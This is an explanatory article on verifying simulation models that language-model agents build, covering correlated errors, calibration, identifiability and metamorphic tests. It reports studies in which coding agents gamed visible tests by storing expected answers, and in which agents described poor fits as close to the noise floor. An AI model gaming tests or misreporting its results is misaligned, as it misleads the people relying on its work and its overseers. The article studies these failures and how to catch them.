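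*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar results on a wider set of tasks. In the study, 12 language models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs for the same problem failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. A vote among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% if all five came from the same language model. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Many of these language models were small or already old in 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents.

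Stronger models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that in a set of 71 language models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models. For code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, so the trend may depend on the kind of task.

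In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when language models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

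Shared mistakes can also make a language model look biased towards related models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. This can happen without bias, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when its own answer contains the same mistake. Graders also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own were wrong. An agent that assumes a 12-minute consultation always lasts 12 minutes would likewise approve the defective clinic program, and a language model that judges a simulator's answers could also approve mistakes it shares.

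### Tests the builder can see

A check can also lose its value if the builder adjusts the program to pass it. Suppose an agent knows that its clinic program must report an average stay of 60 minutes. The program gives every patient exactly 12 minutes and reports an average stay of 36, so the agent raises the time per patient to 13.15 minutes, which brings the average stay to 60. The program now passes the test with two errors, because the time per patient still doesn't vary and its average is now wrong as well.

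A test that the agent has not seen would reveal the problem. With three arrivals an hour instead of four, the average stay should be 30 minutes, but the adjusted program gives about 26. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this effect in coding agents as the difference between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The difference grew as tasks became more complex. Some agents wrote features that worked separately but not together, and others stored the answers to the visible tests in a table.

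Only the stored answers are clearly cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, and so uses a language model to look for copied answers in the code. The distinction matters less to someone relying on the clinic model, since the reported stay is wrong either way.

Agents seem more likely to game the tests when a task is unclear. *EvilGenie* (2025) found gaming far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although it had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones. If the request doesn't specify what the program should do, the visible tests may be the best guide an agent has.

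### Human review and cheap rebuilding

An independent reviewer can do things that a second build can't. In the factory study, an engineer could have asked whether demand had doubled before or after somebody made the starting model. The forecasting results also suggest that people's errors may overlap less than language models' errors do. But Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira did not measure how many of the 30 silent errors an outside engineer would have found. The wrong crane had remained in a published model that experts built, and a reviewer reading 1,000 lines of code can easily miss a wrong rule that looks plausible.

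The main argument for rebuilding a model is its low cost. Building the whole workshop in SimPy cost about $2 and took 14 minutes, so Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira consider it affordable to build a model twice for any decision that matters. A rebuild also gives numbers for every scenario, so people can see where the two models differ and look there. Somebody still has to work out which model is wrong, and for the workshop this required a person who could examine the FlexSim model stage by stage.

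Rebuilding is weakest as a check when both builders start from the same text. Using another company's language model or another simulator may remove some shared errors, but neither can correct a misleading specification. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that dealt with this by preparing two independent specifications and comparing them before anyone wrote the programs. If agents do the programming, a firm could use the time it saves to have a second person observe the system and describe it without seeing the first description. In the clinic, that person could discover by timing a few consultations that they don't all last 12 minutes, even if every agent had assumed they did.

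## Fitting structure and parameters to measurements

A program that simulates a clinic can pass every check on its code and still represent the clinic inaccurately. Finding such errors requires comparing the program's output with measurements. An automated system usually uses the same comparison to improve the model, adjusting its parameters and sometimes its structure. Changing both can improve the fit, but it also allows more models to fit equally well.

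### What measurements can settle

The clinic's heating equation makes a small example, with heater power P, heat capacity C and now an unknown heat loss k instead of 100 watts per degree:

C · dT/dt = P − k(T − U)

A residual is a measurement minus the model's output for the same moment. If a thermometer reads 19.6 degrees and the model gives 20.1, the residual is −0.5. Modellers often summarise residuals with the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared residual. If the thermometer's readings scatter by 0.2 degrees around the true temperature, even a perfect model has an error of about 0.2, called the noise floor. An error well above the noise floor means the fit is systematically wrong.

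Sometimes no parameter values can remove the error. Suppose patients keep opening the door on Monday mornings, and the equation doesn't account for this. The remaining difference between the system and the model at its best parameter values is called the model discrepancy. A calibration program may hide part of it by raising k, but k then no longer describes the walls. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan included a separate term for the discrepancy in calibration, so that the parameters need not absorb it.

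A parameter is identifiable if the measurements determine its value. Temperature readings alone can't determine the building's heat capacity C, the heater's power P or the heat-loss coefficient k, because doubling all three leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged. A 1,500-watt heater in a building that loses 100 watts per degree produces the same readings as a 3,000-watt heater in one that loses 200 and stores twice the heat. Another year of temperature readings wouldn't help, but one reading from a power meter would. A parameter can also be identifiable in theory but not in practice, because its effect is too small to distinguish from noise.

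### Two carts that move as one

Measurements can leave a model's structure open too, which is underdetermination. Suppose two carts are bolted together and at least one of them has friction. With masses m₁ and m₂, friction coefficients d₁ and d₂, and a push F, their common speed v follows

(m₁ + m₂) · dv/dt = F − (d₁ + d₂)v

Only the sum of the two friction coefficients affects the motion. If a push of 20 newtons brings the carts to a top speed of 2 metres a second, the coefficients add up to 10, but no recording of the carts' speed can determine either one.

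When two carts are linked, an engineer who wants to redesign one needs to know which of them has the friction. If the first cart has all of it, halving that cart's friction doubles the top speed to 4 metres a second. If the second cart has all of it, the same change has no effect. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) use a similar pair of linked parts to distinguish between models that only fit the data, models that fit it with physically justifiable terms, and models that fit it with terms that correspond to the real parts of the device. Only the last kind is a safe starting point for the next version of a product.

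### Agents as suppliers

Companies often buy simulation models from engineering offices. The client provides a description of a device and some recorded data, and accepts the model if it matches the data closely enough. Frochte and Schmidt used language-model agents as the supplier to study what passing this test establishes about a model.

The researchers tested 16 configurations, each a language model with its harness and settings. Two used models from Anthropic, three used models from OpenAI, and eleven used open-weight models, which a firm can run on its own computers if they are small enough. Each agent had to build a Modelica model from standard library components, write its own program to fit the parameters, and report the errors. It had one attempt and received no feedback.

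Four of the five systems were simulations with added noise: a mass on a spring, a sled on a spring, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-driven drive train. The fifth was a real switching magnet, measured in a laboratory. The descriptions were deliberately incomplete. The one for the mass on a spring omitted the damper and the one for the sled omitted friction, so the agent had to infer both from the data.

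| Check | What a model needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Conformance | It compiles, and its physics consists of permitted library components |
| Parameters | Its fitted values lie close to independently known ones |
| Behaviour | Its error is at most √2 times the noise in every experiment the agent received |
| Physical invariant | The motor's mechanical power equals its electrical power to within 1% |
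| Reading | An expert judges whether an engineer could adapt the model to a changed device |

A model that failed the conformance check could not pass any other check. The other checks were independent of one another. The expert reading covered only seven models of the magnet. Frochte and Schmidt also compared each model file with the agent's report about it.

The √2 follows from how errors add up. Each residual consists of noise n and the model's own error b, and its square is n² + 2nb + b². If the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the model's error, the middle term averages out. With σ for the typical size of the noise and B for that of the model error,

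root-mean-square error = √(σ² + B²)

If a model's error is as large as the noise, the root-mean-square difference between its predictions and the measurements is √2 · σ, or about 1.41 times the noise. A threshold at this value therefore accepts models whose own error is no larger than the noise. The threshold is a convention, but the results hardly depend on it. Raising it from 1.3 to 1.6 times the noise increases the number of accepted models only from 84 to 87.

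### Many models for one drive train

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved all four simulated tasks in every attempt, meaning the simulation models they built passed the conformance and behaviour checks. Most of these results rest on three attempts per task, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate of 29%. Seven of the 16 language models never reached the noise floor, and Frochte and Schmidt dropped them after three tasks. The other nine succeeded in 85 of 138 attempts on the simulated systems.

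| System | Accepted models | Different assemblies, at least | Different physical mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Sled on a spring | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Motor with flywheel | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Drive train | 27 | 13 | 2 |

An assembly is a particular set of components. Much of the variety among assemblies exists because the library offers a combined spring and damper as well as separate springs and dampers.

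The two mechanisms for the drive train differ physically. In the simulated original, friction grows with speed. Some agents instead used a constant friction torque of about 17.4 newton metres, and their models passed. After start-up, the output shaft always turned at nearly the same speed, so the speed-dependent friction varied by less than 3 newton metres, while the brake applied between 50 and 600 newton metres.

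When both versions are fitted equally carefully, the error stays within 1.03 times the noise in every experiment. The sum of squared residuals, in units of the noise, differs between the versions by about 300 over some 14,000 residuals. If the noise is normally distributed, the data are e¹⁵⁰ times more probable under the correct friction law. But the fit differs by only about 1%, so a client who accepts any error up to √2 times the noise will never notice the difference. On a real device, a discrepancy could easily be larger than 1%.

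The friction law mattered for the sled as soon as the device changed. When Frochte and Schmidt raised the sled's mass or spring stiffness by half and made the same change in the 19 accepted models, only six models stayed within the threshold throughout. For the two systems without such a gap in the data, all 39 accepted models stayed within it throughout.

### The motor that creates energy

Qwen3.8, the smallest language model in the study, built an accepted drive-train model that takes in 32.9 kJ of electrical energy during the first experiment and delivers 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy. The drive-train model has an error of 1.03 times the noise in every experiment, and it also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen.

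When a motor of this type turns at speed ω, it generates a voltage kω that opposes the battery, and when a current i flows, it produces a torque ki. The constant k is the same in both, so the electrical power entering the conversion, kω × i, equals the mechanical power leaving it, ki × ω. Modelica's library has a component with a single k that guarantees this. The agent instead built the conversion from a voltage source, a torque source and two multipliers, and fitted the two constants separately. It got 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque, so the conversion in its model puts out about 1.89 times the energy it takes in.

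The fit can't correct this mistake. With separate constants kₑ for the voltage and kₜ for the torque, the current follows

L · di/dt = U − Ri − kₑω

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. Halving U, R, L and kₑ halves both sides of the equation, so the current stays the same. The torque kₜi then stays the same too, and so does the speed. A steady run with round numbers shows the effect:

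| | Correct motor | Electrical side halved |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 200 V | 100 V |
| Resistance | 1 Ω | 0.5 Ω |
| Voltage constant kₑ | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Torque constant kₜ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Current | 20 A | 20 A |
| Speed | 150 rad/s | 150 rad/s |
| Electrical power converted | 3,600 W | 1,800 W |
| Mechanical power delivered | 3,600 W | 3,600 W |

The client had recorded only current and speed, which are identical in both columns and would remain so under any load, so more recordings of them would not expose the fault. A voltmeter on the battery or a data sheet would, because the agent's battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by a factor of about 1.87. Comparing the two powers would also expose the fault, and takes one simulation without a voltmeter or data sheet.

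This fault was rare. Of 68 conformant models that contained a motor, 64 used the library's component. Qwen3.8 built the other four and used one constant for both rules in three of them.

Frochte and Schmidt fixed the task texts, the rules on components and the behaviour threshold before they graded anything. They added the power check, the comparison of files with reports, and the five unseen experiments later, each after the existing checks had passed or misjudged a model. They then applied each addition to all the models it suited. An automated procedure with only the original checks would have accepted the energy-creating motor. Somebody had to recognise that fault before the power check could be added to catch others like it.

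### Poor fits that the agents delivered anyway

Most failures were much easier to spot. Of the conformant attempts on the simulated systems, 48 failed the behaviour check. In two of them, the agent had not written the fitted values into the file. Of the other 46, 40 exceeded the threshold even on the data used for fitting, with a median error of 3.6 times the noise. The task text gave the noise level, so the agent could have detected these 40 failures by dividing its fitting error by that level.

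In 23 of the 40 cases the agent delivered the model even though its own report mentioned an error above the noise or a weakness in the model's structure, so this was not simply an oversight. In 11 the agent described the fit as close to the noise when its own figures put the error above the threshold. One agent reported an error of 0.858 amperes where the noise was 0.5, and wrote that its errors were "at or just above the noise floor". By the formula above, its model error was about 0.7 amperes.

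Many of these poor fits had the same cause. The agents received the force on the mass or the sled as samples taken every 0.05 seconds. Connecting the samples with straight lines turns a sudden jump from 0 to 5 newtons into a ramp and delays it slightly, and the fitting program then distorts the parameters to compensate. For this reason, eight attempts by three language models put the first system's mass about 1% too low, and eight attempts with models from four companies put the sled's mass about 2.5% off. Of 22 poor fits on these two systems, 17 used straight lines, and none of the 38 accepted models did. Agreement between models from different companies would have been misleading here, as with independently written programs.

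The task had not specified an acceptable error. In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of agent and task that had mostly failed, this time stating the error threshold in the task text. A second version also told the agent to compare its errors with the threshold, repair the model if necessary, and admit any remaining shortfall. The table shows how many attempts solved the task.

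| Agent and task | Original text | Threshold stated | Threshold and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, mass on a spring | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, sled | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In 23 of the 24 attempts with a stated threshold, the agent made the comparison, and no agent called a failing fit close to the noise any more. These combinations were chosen for their failures, so the table doesn't measure how much the threshold would help agents in general. Agents given the threshold also still had to work out what was wrong. Every agent that succeeded had found a better way to reconstruct the force. Sonnet usually failed to find one for the sled and said in its report that the fit fell short.

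### A real magnet

The magnet had no known correct model, and no model could match its measurements to within the noise. For example, a real armature can bounce after an off-centre impact and shift part of the curve by a fraction of a millisecond. Frochte and Schmidt therefore replaced the noise threshold with nine features, such as closing times and peak speeds, each with a tolerance. They settled the list after the first attempt. Of 35 attempts, 14 matched all nine features, whereas only one would have passed a threshold on the overall error. The test was lenient, since five of the seven models that the magnet's builder rated "not good" also passed.

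The builder then read seven models without knowing which agent had made each one. Two produced curves too similar to tell apart. Opus 5 had built one from the shapes of the yoke and poles, with radii within 10% of the measured values. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, had fitted the other with lengths and areas that matched no dimension of the device, and had counted one air gap twice. The builder would have adapted the first to a new geometry, but he would have refitted the second from the beginning.

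Qwen3.8, the smallest language model, did much better with a better description. It produced no usable simulation model in three attempts from the first text. The builder then supplied the briefing he would give an engineering office, with a drawing, fuller magnetic data and the criteria for assessment. With this, Qwen3.8 produced a usable model in all five attempts, although none matched every feature. For the simulated systems, people had supplied the experiments, the noise levels, the permitted libraries and a page of practical advice, including a warning that Modelica silently fills in missing parameter values.

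### A language model as calibrator

If the structure is fixed, a system only has to find the parameters. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this and compared it with two numerical optimisers. Their simulation model simulates progression through a precancerous stage to anal cancer in HIV-positive men. Its ten free parameters are the yearly probabilities that a precancerous lesion disappears, one for each five-year age group from 30 to 79.

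In each round, the language model received all its earlier guesses and the errors for each age group, then proposed ten new values with a short reason. If the simulation produced too much cancer at 60, for example, it could raise the probability for that age. Software then ran the simulation and returned the errors. Nelder–Mead, a classical method from 1965, moves a cluster of trial points towards better values. BAxUS, a Bayesian optimiser, builds a statistical estimate of the error across the parameter space and uses it to choose the next trial.

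Each method ran ten times without restrictions and ten times with the requirement that the probabilities not rise with age. The error is the sum of squared differences between simulated and published cancer rates.

| Method | Simulations, unrestricted | Simulations, restricted | Median error, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | 486 on average | 21,917 on average | 3.45 × 10⁻⁷ |
| BAxUS | 110 | 110 | 1.33 × 10⁻⁹ |
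| Qwen3.6 27B | 16 | 16 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁹ |

Without the restriction, the language model's median error was about 27 times lower than BAxUS's. It needed far fewer simulations but took four to seven times as long overall, because each guess required a lot of computation on the researchers' workstation. It would save time if each simulation took several minutes to run. Nelder–Mead ran 21,917 simulations, but nearly all of the extra ones tested forbidden values. An analyst could avoid those by having it search over the drops from one age group to the next, which only have to be zero or positive.

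The very low error in the unrestricted runs is a poor guide to the quality of the parameters. The published rates cover only eight age groups, from 40 to 79, so ten parameters are being fitted to eight numbers. In one unrestricted run, the language model's final probabilities were 28.7% at ages 40–44 and 32.1%, 29.5%, 31.0% and 29.8% in the next four groups. The simulated cancer rates matched the targets to within 0.5%, but there is no medical reason for the probabilities to rise and fall in this way. Published estimates of a rare cancer are unlikely to be accurate to within 0.5%, so the language model was probably fitting errors in the estimates as well.

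The restriction removed the zigzag but made the fit slightly worse. People supplied the restriction, using knowledge of the disease that was not in the eight targets. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues could add it to the language model's instructions as one sentence, while BAxUS needed nine numerical constraint functions. People also supplied the simulation model, the range for each parameter, and the targets.

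### Proposing a structure and then calibrating it

Like PRET and inductive process modelling, *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) first proposes a structure and then fits it, but it uses a language model to propose the structure. The language model reads a description of the system and writes the code for a simulator with free parameters, which a numerical method then fits to data. Software turns the remaining errors into a short text, for instance that the simulator overestimates intensive-care occupancy at weekends. The language model uses this text to revise the structure before the next round of fitting.

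G-Sim can estimate parameters using an evolutionary search, which returns one best set of values, or simulation-based inference. Simulation-based inference runs the simulator with many parameter values and trains a neural network to estimate which values are plausible given the data.

Holt and colleagues tested G-Sim on three systems that they had simulated themselves. They scored its predictions by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the predicted outcomes would have to shift to match the true ones, so lower is better.

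| Method | Covid-19 epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (a neural network) | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| Code written once, not calibrated | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| Code written once, then calibrated | 0.47 | 9.89 | 103 |
| G-Sim with evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| G-Sim with simulation-based inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

The language model's first draft beat the neural network on two of the three systems, so the description alone helped a lot. There is less evidence that the revision loop helps. Revising the hospital model hardly changed the result with evolutionary search and improved it greatly only with simulation-based inference. On the supply chain, the differences between G-Sim and the neural network lie within the confidence intervals from five runs.

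Simulation-based inference also estimates how uncertain each parameter is, but Holt and colleagues warn that these estimates assume the structure is correct. For the drive train, it could give a narrow range for a constant friction torque that the real device doesn't have. G-Sim would have to keep several candidate structures at once to represent uncertainty about the structure.

### Choosing an experiment that separates rival models

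If two models fit the existing data, the best next step may be an experiment on which they disagree. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, give the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule that the enzyme works on, or it may attach to the enzyme somewhere else. With S for the amount of the molecule and a dose that doubles the inhibition term, the textbook formulas for the reaction rate are, in convenient units,

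competing: 100S / (2 + S)

attaching elsewhere: 100S / (2(1 + S))

At S = 0.1, the model in which the drug competes with the molecule predicts a rate of 4.8, and the model in which the drug attaches elsewhere predicts 4.5. Noisy measurements may not separate the two. At S = 100 the predicted rates are 98 and 50, because a large amount of the molecule displaces a competing drug but not one that attaches elsewhere. One measurement at S = 100 therefore distinguishes the models better than many at S = 0.1.

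Yuh and colleagues automate this choice. A language model proposes formulas, and a numerical program fits each one and calculates how probable it is given the data. The program then picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. If two formulas are equally probable, an experiment certain to tell them apart yields one bit of information about which is right, and an experiment for which both predict the same result yields none. The program adds the information the experiment would give about each formula's parameters, because a measurement can help identify the right formula or estimate its parameters.

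These probabilities only compare the formulas in the current pool. If the right one is missing, more experiments can't add it, which was also the problem with the Model Base and SINDy's library. The program therefore shows the language model where the current formulas fit badly, and the language model proposes new ones. On four simulated benchmarks, this method predicted new outcomes more accurately than the other agents tested and found the exact formula more often. In three of the benchmarks, Yuh and colleagues hid the variable names and the subject, so Claude Opus 5.5 could not simply recognise an enzyme problem and recall the usual law.

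*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses a similar loop with GPT-5.6 Luna and chooses experiments on which the candidate models disagree most. For simulated chemical reactions, the agent started with three measurements and chose 22 more. It learned from fewer experiments than the rival methods, but its accurate predictions didn't always come from the right law. After 15 measurements of one reaction, its formula passed the accuracy test even though it multiplied the correct formula by three unnecessary factors. For another reaction, it chose the wrong formula and failed. People had also given it nine standard reaction laws to start with, and nine of the benchmark's 57 reactions follow standard laws.

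*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, tells agents to avoid conditions so extreme that the candidate mechanisms all predict the same result. For example, both formulas would give a rate of zero if there were enough of the drug to stop the enzyme completely. The instructions also favour experiments that separate many candidates over those that separate only the two most likely.

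All of this assumes that some permitted experiment can settle the question. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) adds a program that checks whether one exists. The program builds a sensitivity matrix with a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter. Each entry gives the change in that measurement for a small change in that parameter. In the heating example, raising C, P and k together by 1% changes no temperature reading, so the matrix has three columns but a rank of two. The program reports the combination of parameters that the data do not determine, then tests whether any experiment of the same kind could determine it.

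An identifiability check has three possible results: the data suffice and the agent should keep looking, a better experiment of the same kind would help, or only a different kind of experiment would help. The thermometers in the clinic are an example of the third. Shetty and Braga-Neto ran the check on 62 standard systems of equations. The parameters of 60 were identifiable from the start, one system needed another starting condition, and no permitted experiment would have been enough for the last, an electrical circuit. In another benchmark, they found two simulated worlds whose grading rewards a distinction that no allowed experiment can reveal. All 15 models that accurately predicted the motion in those worlds failed the grade for explanation.

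Nobody has tried this check on the energy-creating motor, but the check should have flagged that model, because scaling the battery voltage, resistance, inductance and voltage constant together changes neither current nor speed. It would not have flagged the wrong friction law, because the matrix describes only one model's parameters and can't show whether a model with another structure fits just as well. Finding that out requires comparing rival models, as in Murphy's method.

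Frochte and Schmidt looked for an experiment that would distinguish the two friction laws at the client's tolerance. Doubling the largest load was not enough, so they had to brake the drive almost to a standstill, at about four times the usual current. An agent could work out that it needs this experiment, but the owner of a real drive train might not allow it.

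## Testing whether the model can answer a new question

People mostly want simulation models for situations they haven't recorded. The clinic's manager has months of records from working with one clinician and wants to know how long patients would stay if the clinic had more capacity. Adding capacity is an intervention, meaning a change to the system, and the model has to predict its effect because the old records don't contain it.

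### One set of records, two predictions

Suppose two agents each write a clinic program with a setting for capacity, c. In the first program, c is the number of clinicians, who share one queue. In the second, there is always one clinician, and the program divides every consultation length by c. When c = 1, both programs produce the same departure time for every patient if given the same arrivals and consultation lengths, so no record of the one-clinician clinic, however long, can be evidence for one program over the other.

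With c = 2 they come apart. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the three patients from the DEVS example, the stays in minutes are:

| Patient | One clinician, both programs | Second clinician | Clinician twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Cara | 16 | 10 | 5 |

The long-run averages differ too. If the clinician works twice as fast, consultations average 6 minutes, and the same reasoning as for the original clinic gives W = 6L + 6. Since L = W/15 as before, W = 0.4W + 6, so patients stay for 10 minutes on average, compared with 60 in the original clinic.

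Two clinicians take a little more work. Let p₀ be the share of time when the clinic is empty, p₁ the share when it holds one patient, and so on. In the long run, the number of patients rises from 0 to 1 as often as it falls from 1 to 0. Patients arrive every 15 minutes on average, and a patient who is alone leaves after 12 minutes on average, so p₀/15 = p₁/12 and p₁ = 0.8p₀. With two or more patients present, both clinicians are working and somebody leaves every 6 minutes on average. Hence p₁/15 = p₂/6, which makes p₂ = 0.4p₁, and each further share is 0.4 times the one before. The shares add up to 1:

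p₀ + 0.8p₀(1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = p₀ + 0.8p₀/0.6 = 1

This gives p₀ = 3/7 and p₁ ≈ 0.343. The average number of patients present is

L = p₁(1 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.4² + …) = p₁/0.6² ≈ 0.952

and the average stay is W = 15L ≈ 14.3 minutes.

A second clinician can't help a patient who is alone in the building, so the average stay can never drop below the 12 minutes of a consultation. The fast clinician gives shorter stays but longer waits, which average 4.0 minutes compared with 2.3.

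Whether the difference matters depends on the question. The manager wanted to know the average stay to within five minutes, and the two predictions are 4.3 minutes apart, so either program would do. But if the manager asks what share of patients have to wait at all, the answers are 23% with two clinicians and 40% with one fast clinician.

### Replicative, predictive and structural validity

Zeigler and Sarjoughian distinguish three kinds of validity. The weakest is replicative validity, the agreement within an experimental frame described earlier. Cooley and Solano, in *Agent-Based Model (ABM) Validation Considerations*, describe it more simply as matching data that the system has already generated. The two descriptions are not always equivalent, because a frame may allow experiments that nobody has run. A history check, which compares the model's output with recorded behaviour, covers only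 the experiments that have been recorded.

Predictive validity also requires the model to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Before it can do this, someone must put it into a state that corresponds to the system's. For example, if six people are in the waiting room at 11 o'clock, the clinic program should start with six patients waiting and then predict the afternoon correctly. In the forest example, the observer at this level knows whether the vegetation was already dry.

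Structural validity requires each step and component of the model to work as it does in the system. A program could predict the clinic's afternoons from a table of past afternoons without being structurally valid.

For the clinic with one clinician, both capacity programs can have all three kinds of validity. Each has a real queue and a clinician who sees patients in order. They differ only in a rule that the one-clinician clinic never uses, so testing them more thoroughly on that clinic wouldn't help choose between them. The first program is right if the manager intends to hire somebody, and the second is right if the manager intends to buy equipment that halves the length of consultations.

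### Whether anyone can show that a model is valid

Modellers disagree about how much any test can establish. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others held that tests can only show that a model is invalid.

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the best-known case that it is impossible to verify a model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of proving something true, and accept that the purely mathematical parts of a model can be verified. They were concerned with models that governments use to justify decisions, such as whether a site in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste.

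One reason is that such systems are open, meaning that things outside the model can always affect the result. Their example is the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the writer goes out because of a death in the family, which the statement didn't allow for. A groundwater model is similarly incomplete, because modellers measure the properties of rock at small scales and then have to assume values for blocks that may be kilometres across. Any of these assumptions may be at fault if the model's prediction fails, and even a successful prediction may result from two wrong assumptions cancelling each other out.

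The other reason is logical, since a model can match the data without being true. If a writer stays home when it rains, finding the writer at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Several models can also match the same data, as with the drive train's two friction laws. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that a match confirms a model only to a degree, and that more numerous and more varied matches confirm it more strongly.

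They are also sceptical of the usual way of testing a calibrated model, which is to fit it to one part of the records and compare it with the rest. They write that the comparison typically goes badly, so the modellers adjust the parameters again and the second part of the records becomes more calibration data. Even a model that matches all the records may fail later. They cite a review of five studies that checked old forecasts, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed unexpectedly.

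Sargent offers a way round the objection by judging a model's validity relative to its purpose. The model then has to be accurate enough for that purpose, but it doesn't have to be true. Establishing that a model is valid everywhere in its intended range is often too costly, so modellers run tests until they have enough confidence to use it.

Oreskes and colleagues had already considered this reply. The plan for testing the Nevada models required only that they be adequate for a given purpose, complying with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. A modeller who can't reach the required accuracy can also ask for a more lenient requirement, and somebody has to decide what is acceptable. This is a good objection to letting an automated system set its own threshold, but a weaker one to Sargent, who wants the modellers and the people paying for the model to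 agree on the threshold and a minimum set of tests before development starts.

The two positions differ less about evidence than their vocabulary suggests. Sargent doesn't treat passing many tests as a guarantee either. He says that when nobody can collect data on a system's behaviour, it is usually impossible to have high confidence in a model of it, and in that case he recommends exploring the model's behaviour and comparing it with other models.

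The clinic with a second clinician is such a system until somebody tries it. If the manager brought in a temporary clinician for a day, they could probably tell from about 30 consultations whether the average length was still 12 minutes or had dropped to 6. Without a trial, the manager can still test whether the program responds to an extra clinician as the clinic's rules imply.

### Programs that reproduce history and ignore the change

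*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often checking a simulator against past records lets wrong answers through. In one example, every applicant for a loan spends exactly one day filling in a form. A language model wrote a simulator that read each applicant's time from the records but used a constant of one day instead. The simulator reproduced every recorded outcome, and the platform that built it accepted it with a perfect score. When asked what would happen if one applicant finished the form in a second, it predicted a time that was a day too late. The error also affected the results for other applicants waiting for the same staff.

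The study covers 86 programs from three platforms and four domains: loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and IT operations. OTF-Tools turns a document about a process into a simulator and accepts the simulator if it reproduces hidden outcomes closely enough. The researchers revised the OTF-Tools code because the original often failed on their documents for mechanical reasons. DEVS-Gen writes a program component by component. The third platform is a plain coding agent that writes a simulator and runs it once on an example. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 built 62 of the programs across all three platforms, and open-weight models built the other 24 on OTF-Tools.

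The 547 test questions each change one thing and ask for one result, such as when a certain case would finish if a technician were away for a morning. An answer counts as correct if it is within one second or one item of the reference answer. This precision is only possible if each case keeps the same random numbers after the change. A shared random seed doesn't ensure this, because adding one case can shift the numbers that every later case receives. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues therefore assigned each random number in the loan and pharmacy processes to a particular case and step, and printed the numbers in the document. Removing one applicant then leaves the other applicants' numbers unchanged. The other two domains involve no chance.

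Some questions are about changes that make no difference, such as the absence of a technician who never handled the case. Without these questions, a checker could do well just by rejecting every answer that equals the recorded value.

### Tests that need no correct answer

The researchers' software, Vouch, uses metamorphic tests to decide whether to release a program's answer to a question. These tests check whether the output changes as it should when the input changes, so they don't require a known correct answer. For the loan program, Vouch gives another applicant an extra hour of work on the form. That applicant's results must change, but nothing that happened before the form may change. The faulty program fails because its output stays the same.

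Vouch uses different tests for other kinds of change. A worker must not start a task while absent. Removing a case must remove its records and leave everything before its arrival unchanged. If a pool gains a worker, nothing may change before the first task that had to wait for that pool, and the case that was waiting must change. If a program prints a list of its tasks, Vouch also checks that each task lasts as long as the document states.

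These rules separate the two capacity programs, which the records couldn't do. With a second clinician, Ana's consultation must still take 20 minutes and Ben must no longer wait until minute 20. The first program passes, but the second fails because it cuts Ana's consultation to 10 minutes. The test works because whoever wrote it knew that adding a clinician doesn't make the others work faster. If the manager were buying faster equipment, the same test would reject the right program and accept the wrong one.

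Vouch releases an answer only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The request fits the document. The case, worker pool or step exists, and the new value is possible.
2. The program exactly reproduces the recorded outcomes of the run that the question is about.
3. The program has no earlier failure on record for this kind of change to this target.
4. No test for the question fails.
5. At least one test that exercises the changed input runs and passes.

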